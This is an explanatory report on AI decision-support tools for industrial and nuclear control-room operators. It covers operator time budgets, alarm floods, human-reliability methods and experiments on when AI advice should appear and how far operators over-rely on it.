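# AI advice to industrial operators under time pressure: workload, agency and decision authority

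## What operators do and what AI suggestions add

An operator monitors and controls a plant, a power grid or a production line during a shift. For most of the shift, automatic equipment makes the adjustments and the operator watches. When something breaks, the operator has to work out what happened and respond, often within minutes and sometimes within seconds. Suppliers of industrial control systems now sell software called decision support systems to help with this. These systems read the same sensors and alarms as the operator and display an AI suggestion, which can be a diagnosis, a recommended action, a set of options or a computed setting. The operator may accept or reject the suggestion. Many of the newest systems contain large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.

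### Inside a control room

Sensors throughout a plant measure temperatures, pressures, flows and liquid levels. Automatic controllers compare each reading with a target and move a valve, pump or heater to close the gap. If a reading crosses a limit that engineers have set, an alarm sounds and a message appears on the operator's screen. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) built a simulated chemical plant. It has one reactor and one distillation column and makes about four tonnes of acetone an hour. Even this small plant has eight control loops, 22 alarms and five pairs of pumps, with one pump in each pair running and the other on standby. A real refinery can have thousands of alarms.

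A separate safety system works alongside the controllers and shuts equipment down when a reading reaches a dangerous level, without needing human approval. The simulated plant has 11 of these protective functions. Controllers hold a pressure or a level steady, but they generally cannot detect that a heat exchanger is failing and that the plant should run slower until someone repairs it. The safety system prevents the worst outcome by stopping the plant. As Vyas and Mercangöz point out, neither the controllers nor the safety system necessarily picks the right corrective action after a fault, so the choice usually falls to the operator, who has to make it before the plant reaches a protective shutdown.

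Grid control rooms cover a larger area and can have less time to respond. Afzal, Prouzeau and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms*, studied the people who run Australia's eastern electricity market, a network of roughly 40,000 kilometres. Each operator has seven screens, and a large shared screen helps them coordinate with a second control centre. The written emergency procedures are Word documents in folders of hundreds, and operators have to find the right one by hand during the emergency. The team talks little in normal operation but much more when something unexpected happens, partly because operators can't easily see on the system what their colleagues are doing and have to tell each other. Emergencies can develop very quickly. In September 2016, bad weather damaged a line in South Australia, and 90 seconds later the whole state had lost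 power.

### One disturbance, from alarm to check

The distillation column in the simulated plant makes a convenient example. Vapour rises to the top of the column, where a water-cooled condenser turns it back into liquid. Vyas and Mercangöz model the pressure there as a simple balance:

dP/dt = (V − F) / C

V is the vapour arriving, F is the vapour that the condenser turns to liquid, and C is a constant for how much vapour the space can take up per unit of pressure. If dirt builds up in the condenser and reduces its cooling power, F drops below V and the pressure rises. In many plants, a controller compensates for a while by opening the cooling-water valve further, which masks the fault. By the time the alarm sounds, the valve is already fully open and cannot supply any more cooling.

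The high-pressure alarm does not identify the cause, which could be a dirty condenser, a failed cooling-water supply, too much steam in the boiler at the foot of the column, or an inaccurate pressure sensor. The operator compares trends to tell these apart. If cooling water is flowing normally and the steam has not changed, the operator suspects the condenser itself. According to *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026), operators at this stage use alarms, procedures, piping and instrument drawings, trends, and interlocks, which are automatic rules that block or force certain equipment states.

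The operator then has to choose between cutting steam, which reduces vapour but makes the product less pure, and cutting feed, which reduces output. The operator decides to cut steam, enters the new target, and watches whether the pressure curve bends. If it does not, either the diagnosis was wrong or the cut was too small, and the operator starts again with less time. Meanwhile, the original fault has been setting off other alarms, for low liquid level and for temperatures along the column. Afzal and colleagues cite observations of nuclear plant operators in which more than half of the alarms were redundant and made it harder to follow what the plant was doing.

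### How much a suggestion decides

An AI suggestion can come at any point in this sequence. The kinds of suggestion below are ordered by how much of the decision they leave to the operator, from most to least.

| Kind of suggestion | What the software settles | What stays with the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked alarms | Which alarms deserve attention first | Cause, response and timing |
| Diagnosis | The likely cause | Checking the cause, choosing a response |
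| Several options with evidence | Which responses are worth considering | The choice among them |
| One recommended action | The response | Accepting it, or finding a better one |
| Computed setting | The response and its exact size | Accepting or changing a number |
| Action carried out unless vetoed | Response, size and timing | Objecting before it happens |

Emerson's *Ovation Alarm Insight Agent*, a tool for power and water plants that runs language models on on-site hardware, is an example of ranked alarms. When hundreds of alarms arrive together, it condenses them into a short summary with the likely driver at the top and a note on what to check first. That note is already a tentative diagnosis, so the tool fits more than one row of the table, as real products often do. Emerson's data sheet gives no error rate. Emerson (2026) reports that Romania's largest refinery cut its alarm volume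 by more than 95 percent by removing nuisance alarms and alarms that called for no action. Almost any ranking tool will seem impressive at a plant that has never removed such alarms, so the tool's apparent benefit depends on what it is compared with.

A diagnosis tool has to separate the original fault from its consequences. Emerson's *Ovation Root Cause Agent* (2026) does this with language models and engineers' tables of known faults, and keeps a record that links each conclusion to its evidence. PRO-AID, from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, does a similar job for nuclear plants. According to Slashdot's *Can AI Help Manage Nuclear Reactors?*, it encodes knowledge of the plant as logic for automated reasoning and uses a language model to explain to staff what seems wrong and why.

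Other tools try to predict events before the alarm sounds. Honeywell (2025) reports on a pilot at a refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, where its software forecast five potential events an average of 12 minutes before the alarm, which is a lot of extra time for an operator. But Honeywell does not report how many forecasts were of events that never happened, or how many events the software missed. Without those counts, the five successes are little evidence of how much an operator should trust the software's forecasts.

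Systems that give operators several options with evidence are less common. GridOptions, a tool at the Dutch grid operator TenneT, offers alternative ways of rerouting power around an overloaded line. Bessa's *AINETUS* presents an open-source platform from a European research project. Its display puts warnings about grid risks next to suggestions that operators can adopt. The platform also includes a function that predicts when the AI agent is likely to fail, which operators would want to see beside a suggestion but rarely do.

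Suppliers are now making their largest promises about tools that recommend a single action. Emerson (2026) describes an assistant for start-up sequences, due for release in autumn 2026. If a steam turbine's start-up stalls, the assistant finds the reason and recommends a fix, and a human has to approve any action. Emerson reports that in one early deployment, the assistant found in seconds an unmet start condition that would otherwise have taken hours to find by searching through logic diagrams.

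The simulated acetone plant provides better evidence on the quality of such recommendations, although no operator took part and the language models' proposals went straight to the plant once they passed a check. Vyas and Mercangöz ran 20 fault scenarios. Without intervention, 18 ended in a plant stop, at a cost of $399,000 under the benchmark's assumed prices. With three of the four language models they tried, checking each proposal reduced the stops to between five and eight and recovered $209,000 to $265,000. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, had 13 stops with no check, seven when fixed rules screened its proposals, and 15 when another language model screened them. So the recommendations can be valuable, but a second AI opinion is a poor substitute for rules written by engineers. However, the checks based on simulation used an exact copy of the plant model, which no real site has.

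AI can give the operator a specific number for a control setting. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (Lim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a laboratory rig in which four electric heaters stand in for a reactor core. A neural network takes the last 30 seconds of 25 sensor readings and the requested electric power, then computes the next ten seconds of readings and four settings: heater power, two pump speeds and the position of a dummy control rod. On data not used in training, its settings were off by 2.8 percent on average. The test compared the network's output with a recording, so it does not show what would happen if the settings were used to control the rig.

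Lim and colleagues also had the system forecast the effect of a power increase. The forecast took 0.57 seconds, about 600 times faster than the real process. It underestimated the electric power by 42 percent and most temperatures by 2 to 4 degrees. The paper describes the temperature error as a conservative bias that improves safety margins. This seems backwards, because an operator who raised the power based on that forecast would get a heater about three degrees hotter than expected. The error is small on this rig, but it is in the unsafe direction.

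The clearest working example of a system that acts unless a person vetoes it is outside industry, in American F-16 fighters. Since 2014 they have had software that pulls the aircraft out of a dive when it calculates that a crash is imminent, and the pilot can override it. Honeywell (2026) describes a product for process plants, shown at a petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi, that acts on the operator's behalf, but mentions no veto.

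Chat assistants are hard to place in the table because how much they decide depends on what the operator asks. The Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), which became available to American nuclear plants in August 2026, helps operators search very large collections of documents, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) carries an IEEE Spectrum report that NIVA and a competing product, Nuclearn, are not used in plant operations. The rig that Lim and colleagues built also has a chat window, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o with live sensor data. One of their sample questions asks whether it is safe to increase reactor power, and an answer to that is a recommended action. Yamani, Jackson and colleagues are working towards a similar chat interface for nuclear plant staff. Their *Trustworthiness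 and Trust* (2025) warns that an operator who misses an error in an answer may draw a wrong conclusion about the plant, while one who catches it may stop trusting the tool when it is right.

### Load, awareness, agency and authority

Suppliers often promise that their tools reduce cognitive load and leave the operator in command. These are separate claims, and testing them requires defining some terms.

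Cognitive load, also called mental workload, is the share of a person's attention and working memory that a task takes up. Afzal and colleagues divide it into intrinsic load, which comes from the difficulty of the problem, and extraneous load, which comes from how the information reaches the person. Two faults interacting in one column create intrinsic load. Searching for one Word document among hundreds adds extraneous load, which better software can remove. Stress is the bodily and emotional response to demands that a person feels may exceed what they can handle. Load and stress often rise together, but a busy operator doing familiar work may feel no stress, and one who can do nothing but watch a pressure climb may feel a great deal. Situation awareness means knowing what the plant is doing, why, and what it will do next.

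The sense of agency is the feeling of causing an outcome. Effective agency is the operator's actual power to change what the plant does, on their own judgement and within the response window. The response window is the time between the first usable sign of a problem and the last moment when action can still prevent the harm. Decision authority is the recognised right to make the final choice, whether it comes from the system's design, operating rules or law.

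These can come apart completely. In four of the 20 scenarios in the simulated plant the condenser loses cooling, and when Vyas and Mercangöz went through the single actions open to the agent they found none that could rescue the plant. Put an operator in that position with a good decision support system. The summary is short, the diagnosis is correct, and the tool recommends a steam cut. She is calm and has attention to spare. She cuts the steam, the pressure climbs a little more slowly, and she rightly feels that she caused this. The site's rules give her the final say. A few minutes later the safety system stops the column anyway. Her sense of agency was strong and her decision authority complete, and she had no effective agency over the shutdown. (A combination of actions might have saved the column, since the analysis covered only single ones. She could also have warned the units downstream,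 so her agency over other outcomes was real.)

An operator can also be in control without feeling it. If a pump fails and alarms fill the screen, a frightened operator may feel helpless even though a single command would start the standby pump and solve the problem. In both cases, asking operators whether they felt in control would give the wrong answer.

### Three Mile Island and the ironies of automation

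The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, began on 28 March 1979, when a relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open. The valve's light on the control panel went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but the light showed only whether the valve was receiving the signal to open. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Emergency pumps had started automatically to replace it, but the crew cut them back because a misleading level reading led them to believe that the system held too much water. More than a hundred alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the printer that logged them fell hours behind. About half the reactor core melted. For much of the accident, the operators had the authority and the means to stop it, but they lacked a correct diagnosis, which the displays made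 very hard to reach.

Giving the machine more of the work creates new problems for operators, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave operators the tasks that were too hard to specify, plus the job of watching the machine. Skill at running a plant by hand fades without practice, and people can hardly pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. An operator who has to take over also needs an up-to-date picture of the process, which takes time to build. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automated plants, where people intervene least often, may need the greatest spending on operator training. She also identified a problem that applies directly to AI suggestions. If a computer makes a decision because it can weigh more factors, faster, than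 a person can, the person cannot check its decisions as fast as it makes them.

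## Working out whether a person has time to decide

Bainbridge's point about checking is partly about time, which engineers can estimate before a site installs a decision support system. They can compare how long the plant takes to get from the first sign of trouble to harm with how long an operator takes to respond. This comparison gives a time budget. If the operator's response would take too long, the site has to warn the operator earlier, slow the process down, simplify the task or automate the response.

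### The time budget

The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate the time to harm: the distance between the current reading and the dangerous value, divided by the speed at which the reading is moving.
2. Subtract the detection delay, which is the time before a usable sign reaches the operator's screen.
3. Subtract the time that the corrective action takes to work once the operator has started it.
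4. Subtract a margin for errors in the other estimates.

The first three steps give the response window, and the fourth gives the part of it a careful designer would rely on. In that time the operator has to read the screen, check what it shows, decide, and act.

For the first step, Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, give a formula that they use at the engineering firm Amec Foster Wheeler:

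PST = (PVhaz − PVsp) / (dPV/dt)

PST is the process safety time. PVhaz is the temperature, pressure or level at which the hazardous event happens, PVsp is the value at which the alarm sounds, and dPV/dt is the rate at which that value changes. Nobody knows exactly when a vessel will burst, so Akintoye and Harrow use its design limit as the hazardous value. They then simulate the fault and correct the estimate, because real faults rarely develop at a steady rate.

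Designers can easily count from the wrong moment, because IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants, measures process safety time from the failure, while the formula measures from the alarm. If they start from the failure, they have to subtract the time between the failure and the alarm, which the formula already excludes.

Akintoye and Harrow tried the method on three alarms in the design of a para-xylene plant. They compared the alarms with the 2007 edition of EEMUA 191, a widely used industry guide to alarm systems, which sets a minimum response time of 20 to 30 minutes for any alarm that counts as a safety layer. All three alarms allowed much less time, so the engineers could not count on an operator's response as protection.

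One remedy is to sound the alarm earlier. The last column below shows the most time this could add, assuming the alarm point is moved to the normal operating value and the rate of change stays constant.

| Reading | Normal value | Alarm point | Limit | Most time an earlier alarm could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressor outlet temperature | 62°C | 80°C | 120°C | 45% |
| Column pressure above atmospheric | 0.6 bar | 0.9 bar | 5.3 bar | 7% |
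| Liquid level at the column's foot | 33% | 20% | 5% | 87% |

An alarm set at the normal value would sound constantly, so the real gains would be smaller. For the column pressure, an earlier alarm is practically useless because the pressure rises too fast, and a better display or diagnosis will not slow the rise.

### A tank with nine minutes, or twelve seconds

Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, 2024) built a decision support system for a simulated formaldehyde plant and tested it on 48 volunteers, mostly students. In one scenario, a pump draws methanol out of a tank while nitrogen flows in to fill the space. If the nitrogen supply fails and the pump keeps running, the pressure inside drops and the outside air can crush the tank.

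The safe range runs from 101,200 to 102,600 pascals (Pa), which is close to ordinary air pressure. The critical level is 96,800 Pa. The remedy is a backup nitrogen supply, which takes two minutes to start. The two rates of fall in the table are assumptions, chosen to show how much the result depends on them.

| | Slow fall (assumed) | Fast fall (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | 400 Pa a minute | 2,000 Pa a minute |
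| Time from 101,200 to 96,800 Pa | 11 minutes | 2.2 minutes |
| Time for the backup to start | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Time left for the operator | 9 minutes | 12 seconds |

The table does not include detection delay or margin. A fivefold increase in the rate of fall cuts the operator's time to decide by a factor of 45, because the backup takes two minutes to start at either rate.

The software also needs time to get the diagnosis right. It looks for readings that do not belong together, using this measure of conflict:

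conf = log [ P(e₁) × P(e₂) × … × P(eₙ) / P(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ) ]

The software calculates the probability of the readings occurring together, first as if they were unrelated and then according to the model of the plant. If the first probability is higher, that suggests a fault. For example, automatic control being on and nitrogen flow being nearly zero are each plausible alone, but they rarely occur together in a healthy plant. The software then looks for a fault that would explain both.

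In this scenario, the fault could be either a broken control valve or a failed nitrogen supply, and the software first diagnoses the valve. It re-evaluates after ten seconds and, because the conflict persists, changes the diagnosis to the supply. That delay hardly matters if the operator has nine minutes, but it leaves only two seconds if the operator has 12. An operator who followed the first diagnosis immediately would probably have spent all 12 seconds adjusting a valve that no nitrogen was reaching.

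Software that monitors the nitrogen flow can give the operator more time, because the flow drops before the pressure leaves the safe range. If the pressure was at the top of its range when the supply failed, the operator gains another 42 seconds in the fast case and three and a half minutes in the slow one.

The operator can also slow the fall by reducing pump power, which the software recommends while the backup starts. Suppose the operator does this 30 seconds after the pressure leaves the safe range, and it halves the fast rate. The tank then has 3,400 Pa left to lose at 1,000 Pa a minute, so the last moment to start the backup moves from 12 seconds to 1.9 minutes. A holding action like this can be worth recommending before the diagnosis is certain, provided it does little harm if the diagnosis is wrong.

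Forecasts also have to match the time budget. The software predicts the next ten minutes in one-minute steps. In the fast case, the chance to save the tank with the backup alone passes before the first step ends. In the slow case, the harm is still 11 minutes away when the pressure leaves the safe range, so it falls just beyond the forecast.

### What checking costs

Without a suggestion, the operator has to read the screen, work out the cause, choose a response and carry it out. A good suggestion removes much of the work of finding the cause, but the operator has to check it. It saves time only if reading and checking it is quicker than diagnosing the fault without help.

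Checking a diagnosis is often quicker than making one. Confirming that a supply has failed may take two readings, whereas finding the fault among 80 possible alarms could take many. But some checks amount to repeating the whole diagnosis. An operator who suspects a sensor is faulty has to compare its reading with other instruments, and may need to phone someone on site to look at the equipment.

With only 12 seconds, an operator can read "switch to backup" and press the button, but can hardly compare flow, valve position and pressure first. The suggestion is in practice an instruction, even if the site's rules label it advisory, because the operator has no realistic way to find out whether it is wrong. Following it at once is still sensible if an unnecessary switch does little harm and the software is usually right. But safety then depends on the software's error rate, and the site should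 not count the operator as a check on the software.

An operator who has seen the same fault many times may recognise at a glance that a suggestion fits, especially after watching the pressure for several minutes. So estimates of how long checking takes have to come from trials with the people who will use the system, including trials on faults they have rarely seen.

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, report observations of 92 volunteers on the same simulated plant. The volunteers worked in four groups, one of which had AI suggestions alongside on-screen procedures. Several people did not notice the suggestion straight away. Checking the suggestion against the procedure went wrong for some, who tried to follow both together, saw conflicts, became confused and gave up on the AI.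 Others used the AI mainly when they realised they had no time to work through the procedure.

Amazu and colleagues give no counts for these behaviours, so it is hard to tell how common they were, but they fit the time calculations. People turned to the AI when time was short, which is when they were least able to check it. Mietkiewicz and colleagues recommend decision support for those moments and ordinary procedures when time permits. This makes sense if the tool is reliable in fast-moving faults, but an operator who uses it only in emergencies gets little chance to learn where it fails.

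The on-screen procedures also sometimes left out how long to wait after an action, and participants felt tempted to react immediately. The backup supply takes two minutes to start, which would cause the same problem. An operator who switches over, sees the pressure still falling and doesn't know about the delay may conclude that the switch has failed and undo it.

Software could show operators how much time they have. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, list misjudged time as a cause of late responses. Their proposed screen shows the time left before an automatic shutdown in a colour-coded panel. A true-or-false table beside it shows which conditions for starting a procedure the plant meets, which should make them quicker to check. They have not yet tested the screen with operators.

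However, a countdown to shutdown or harm can mislead operators about how long they have to act. In the fast case, a clock for the methanol tank would show 2.2 minutes when the operator had 12 seconds to start the backup. A more useful clock would count down to the last moment when the operator could take the recommended action, and would change if the recommendation changed.

### What the standards allow

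Safety standards give several figures for human response time. Some limit how much protection a designer may claim that an operator provides, and others limit how many alarms an operator should receive.

According to *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), a company may claim that an alarm and the operator's response together reduce the risk of a major accident by a factor of up to ten, which assumes they fail at least one time in ten. If it claims more, the whole arrangement, including the operator, has to meet the stricter standard for safety instrumented systems. An AI suggestion might help the operator respond faster, but a site would need evidence about the complete chain from sensor to action before claiming more protection.

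Nuclear designers have had more detailed rules. The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (ANSI/ANS-58.8, 1994) set minimum times that a plant's design had to allow before its safety analysis could rely on an operator. *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2014) gives these times, where n is the number of separate manipulations, such as opening a valve.

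| How often the event happens, per reactor | Minutes to diagnose | Minutes to act | Total for one manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least once in 10 years | 5 | 1 + n | 7 |
| Once in 10 to 100 years | 10 | 3 + n | 14 |
| Once in 100 to 1,000,000 years | 20 | 5 + n | 26 |

The figures came from simulator measurements and were meant to cover 95 percent of responses. They do not predict how long a particular crew will take. The American Nuclear Society stated that the intervals were design minimums, not a basis for setting the actual times in procedures or training.

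These rules don't cover the methanol tank, but they give a rough sense of how much time an operator needs. Cutting the pump and switching to the backup counts as two manipulations, which would require eight minutes for a frequent event and 15 for a less frequent one. The slow case allows nine minutes, which would be enough only for a frequent event and would fall short of the 20 to 30 minutes in the guidance for safety alarms.

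Safety analysts have made very different assumptions about how long operators would take to respond to the same fault. Lee and colleagues, who work for a Korean nuclear engineering company, studied a break in the letdown line, a pipe that carries coolant out of the reactor's main circuit. Korean analysts assumed that operators would do nothing for 30 minutes, while the figure for the American design on which the Korean plants were modelled was ten. The 1994 criteria would give seven or 14 minutes, depending on how often analysts expect the break. Lee and colleagues consider 30 minutes too conservative, but a plant that can survive that long without help gives its operators time to check a suggestion. A designer who assumes a shorter time may use the difference for some other purpose.

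The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019, reaffirmed in 2024) replaced the 1994 edition, which is no longer in force. It covers how plants should identify, calculate, validate and track the time limits on manual actions. For AI suggestions, validation and tracking matter most, because a software update can change how long operators take. The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, also reviews the human factors of plant changes that could be significant for safety and that affect the timing or workload of actions in the safety analysis.

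Alarm guidance is less formal. Emerson's *Alarm Management by Numbers* reports that EEMUA 191 and the standards ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 all set the long-term maximum for one operator at an average of 12 new alarms an hour. The figure rests largely on the practical experience of companies on the committees. It allows an average of five minutes per alarm, but alarms can also arrive in a burst after an hour of silence. ISA-18.2 therefore also describes an alarm flood, giving more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example. The current, fourth edition of EEMUA 191 dates from November 2024, so a site that still uses the 20-to-30-minute figure from 2007 should check it against that edition.

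AI suggestions use the same attention that alarms do. If a tool silences ten alarms but adds ten messages of its own, the operator is no better off, even though the alarm statistics have improved.

### Milford Haven

On the morning of 24 July 1994, a thunderstorm disturbed production at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Operators kept one large unit, a catalytic cracker, running. A valve at the outlet of one of its columns had closed, so liquid built up inside, but the control system showed the valve as open. Repeated venting eventually overfilled a drum in the flare system, which burns off unwanted gas, and a corroded pipe broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. The accident injured 26 people and caused about £48 million of damage.

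HSE's investigation found that two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or 25 a minute. If they had shared the alarms equally, each would have had less than five seconds per alarm. At the long-term limit of 12 an hour, one operator would need almost 23 hours to deal with them all.

The explosion came about five hours after the storm, so a time budget based on those two events alone would have looked generous. In principle, the operators could have found the closed valve or shut the unit down well before the final flood. But HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* records that the screens gave no proper overview of the process, the number of alarms made the operators' response less effective, and the operators tried to keep the unit running when it should have shut down.

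A tool that only summarised the 275 alarms might have helped, but it could also have made the false valve position seem more certain. Comparing the flows into and out of the column would have been more useful. The conflict measure in the methanol system makes this kind of comparison, and there would have been hours to make it.

### How error grows as time shrinks

A time budget can suggest that an operator with ten minutes is safe and one with nine is not, when the real difference is small. Human reliability analysis replaces the sharp limit with a probability of error. SPAR-H, a method developed for the NRC and published in 2005, starts with an error probability of 0.01 for diagnosis and multiplies it by factors for stress, training, available time and other conditions. With the other factors at their normal values, time has this effect:

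| Time available for diagnosis | Multiplier | Error probability |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate | Failure assumed | 1 |
| Barely adequate, about two-thirds of the normal time needed | 10 | 0.1 |
| Normal time needed | 1 | 0.01 |
| Up to twice the normal time, and over 30 minutes | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| More than twice the normal time, and over 30 minutes | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

Under SPAR-H, an operator who normally needs nine minutes to diagnose a fault but has only six is ten times as likely to fail as one who has all nine. If a suggestion reduces the normal time to six minutes, the probability of failure drops back to 0.01. Faster software cannot reduce it further through the available-time factor, because SPAR-H makes no allowance for spare time when the operator has less than 30 minutes.

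The steps are convenient but crude. Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *NuHF-Claw*, criticise SPAR-H for its static multipliers and describe a newer NRC method, IDHEAS-ECA, as more comprehensive but laborious. IDHEAS-ECA treats time as two uncertain quantities, the time available and the time required, and estimates the chance that the second exceeds the first:

Pt = P(time required > time available)

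HEP = 1 − (1 − Pt)(1 − Pc)

HEP is the total human error probability, and Pc is the probability of an error even when there is enough time.

Suppose operators have nine minutes to decide, and the time they need without AI is normally distributed with a mean of six minutes and a standard deviation of two. They run out of time in 6.7 percent of cases. If a correct AI suggestion reduces the mean to four minutes and the standard deviation stays the same, the figure drops to 0.6 percent. This calculation does not yet include the effect of wrong suggestions.

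Now assume that one suggestion in ten is wrong, and that an operator who follows it, notices the mistake and starts again needs nine minutes on average. Half of those operators run out of time. Across all cases, 5.6 percent of operators now run out of time, so most of the benefit is gone. These numbers are invented, but the problem is general. A trial that reports the average response time only for correct suggestions leaves out the slow cases, which largely determine whether operators finish in time.

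Xiao and colleagues want to estimate the risk continuously during operation. Their system, which they demonstrated on a simulator of a gas-cooled reactor, uses a computer model of an operator's thinking to predict how long a task will take. A language model estimates the probability of error from current conditions. If the combined risk passes a threshold, the system restricts what the AI may do by itself and requires a human to approve its suggestion. Requiring approval is sensible for a risky action when there is time to spare, but when the risk is high because time is short, waiting for approval uses up some of the remaining time.

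## Choosing when and how a suggestion appears

The designer of a decision support system can show a suggestion as soon as the software produces one, or wait until the operator has formed a view. The designer also chooses whether to show one recommendation or several options, how much explanation to include, and whether the display changes as the time to respond runs out. These choices affect how long operators take and how often they accept wrong suggestions. Most of the evidence comes from short laboratory and online tasks.

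### Advice before or after the operator's own assessment

People who see an answer before they have thought about a problem tend to end up close to that answer, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Time pressure can make this worse because people stop adjusting away from the answer sooner. An operator who reads "dirty condenser" before looking at any trends may therefore accept that diagnosis too easily.

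In experiments published in 2022, Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey tested the timing of automated advice in luggage screening. Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray image. Some worked alone, some had a highly reliable aid, and some had an aid of low reliability. In the first experiment, the advice came before the participant's own inspection. In the second, it came after the inspection but before the final decision.

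In the experiment where advice came first, time pressure reduced performance whether or not people had an aid. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) also report in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* that participants agreed with many of the aid's wrong recommendations. In the experiment where advice came second, time pressure reduced performance only for people working alone. In both experiments, people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

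Rieger and Manzey conclude that an aid can reduce the harm from time pressure, but only if the advice follows the person's own assessment. The "only" is a little too strong, because they compared advice given before the assessment with advice given after it across separate experiments. Their time limit also applied only to inspecting the X-ray, whereas in a control room time keeps running while the operator reads the advice and reconsiders.

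Some other research suggests that time pressure can help when the aid is right. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, participants searched for targets in a simulated drone task. Those with less time depended more on the aid, which improved their overall performance when the aid was highly reliable. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes similar results by Rice and Keller from 2009. People with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than it, while people in a hurry complied and matched or beat it. Rieger and Manzey found no such benefit in either experiment.

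Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, compared the two orders directly. Online participants used a list of symptoms and a set of rules to choose a medicine for a sick alien. The best medicine scored 1, a weaker one that also worked scored 0.5, and the others scored 0. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, the weaker one 20 percent and a wrong one 20 percent, so it would have averaged 0.70 by itself. It gave a reason for each recommendation that participants could check against the rules.

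One group of participants saw the advice together with the puzzle. Another had to answer first and could revise after seeing the advice. A third got a random mix of both formats and no advice, and a fourth worked without AI. To create time pressure, the researchers showed a 60-second countdown for each puzzle. The clock turned red at zero, but participants could keep working.

The first experiment had 159 participants and switched the clocks on and off between five-minute blocks. People who had worked with the clocks kept up much the same pace after the clocks disappeared, which made the two conditions harder to compare. When the advice came first, overreliance was 51 percent without clocks and 56 percent with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the second experiment, each of the 316 participants therefore worked either with or without clocks for a full 20 minutes.

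| Second experiment | Score, no clock | Seconds | Overreliance | Score, with clock | Seconds | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 86 | – | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 | 76 | 41% | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Advice second | 0.79 | 79 | 36% | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |
| Random mix | 0.73 | 76 | 50% | 0.73 | 54 | 44% |

Under time pressure, people who saw the AI's advice first were 14 seconds faster per puzzle than people who saw it second, but they copied more of its bad answers. The two groups scored about the same. The 59 percent overreliance rate includes cases where people copied a suggestion for a weaker medicine that still worked, so it is not the rate at which they accepted harmful advice.

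Swaroop and colleagues conclude that showing advice first is better when time is short. This makes sense for a task where all errors are equally serious and another puzzle always follows. In 20 minutes, a person could solve about 29 puzzles with advice first and 22 with advice second. But an operator dealing with one developing fault gains nothing from being able to solve seven more, and copying a bad answer could do far more harm than a 14-second delay.

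The study also concludes that time pressure changed how the two orders compare. The evidence is good for overreliance, which rose significantly with the clocks when advice came first. It is weaker for speed, because the main analysis compared the two orders separately with and without clocks. Finding a significant difference in only one setting does not prove that the clocks changed the difference.

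Forming a view first also gives only partial protection against wrong advice. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 online participants pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. After the photos disappeared, participants said whether the two faces belonged to the same person, saw the answer from a simulated facial recognition system, and gave a final answer with no time limit. The researchers had told them, correctly, that the system was right 92.3 percent of the time.

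The advice raised average accuracy from 65 to 79 percent, still far below the system's own. When the system was wrong, many participants gave up a correct first answer. They switched to the wrong answer on 33 percent of the pairs where they had called their first answer a guess, and on 7 percent of those where they had been definite. So an operator's first assessment probably protects against wrong advice mainly when the operator is confident in it.

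The paper's title overstates its evidence. Participants changed their answer on 17.7 percent of the two-second pairs and 14.8 percent of the ten-second pairs. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that people who had less time also had more wrong first answers to change. Participants did not accept significantly more of the system's errors under time pressure, but the test included only two system errors at each speed, so it could easily have missed an increase.

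### What it costs to assess first

Answering before seeing the AI's suggestion added 14 seconds in the alien puzzles. It would add much more time in a control room, where the operator would first have to diagnose the fault unaided.

Take the earlier example of operators who have nine minutes to decide. They need six minutes on average without AI, or four with a correct suggestion shown immediately. Suppose that operators who diagnose the fault first then need one more minute to read the suggestion and reconsider. With the same standard deviation of two minutes, the results are:

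| Arrangement | Average time needed | Operators who run out of time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 6 minutes | 6.7% |
| Suggestion first | 4 minutes | 0.6% |
| Suggestion second | 7 minutes | 15.9% |

Under these assumptions, showing the suggestion second makes operators late more often than having no AI. They could avoid this by acting on their own diagnosis without waiting for the suggestion, but then the tool would not be helping them. The table also assumes that the suggestion is right. An operator who follows a wrong suggestion after four minutes would count as on time despite having failed.

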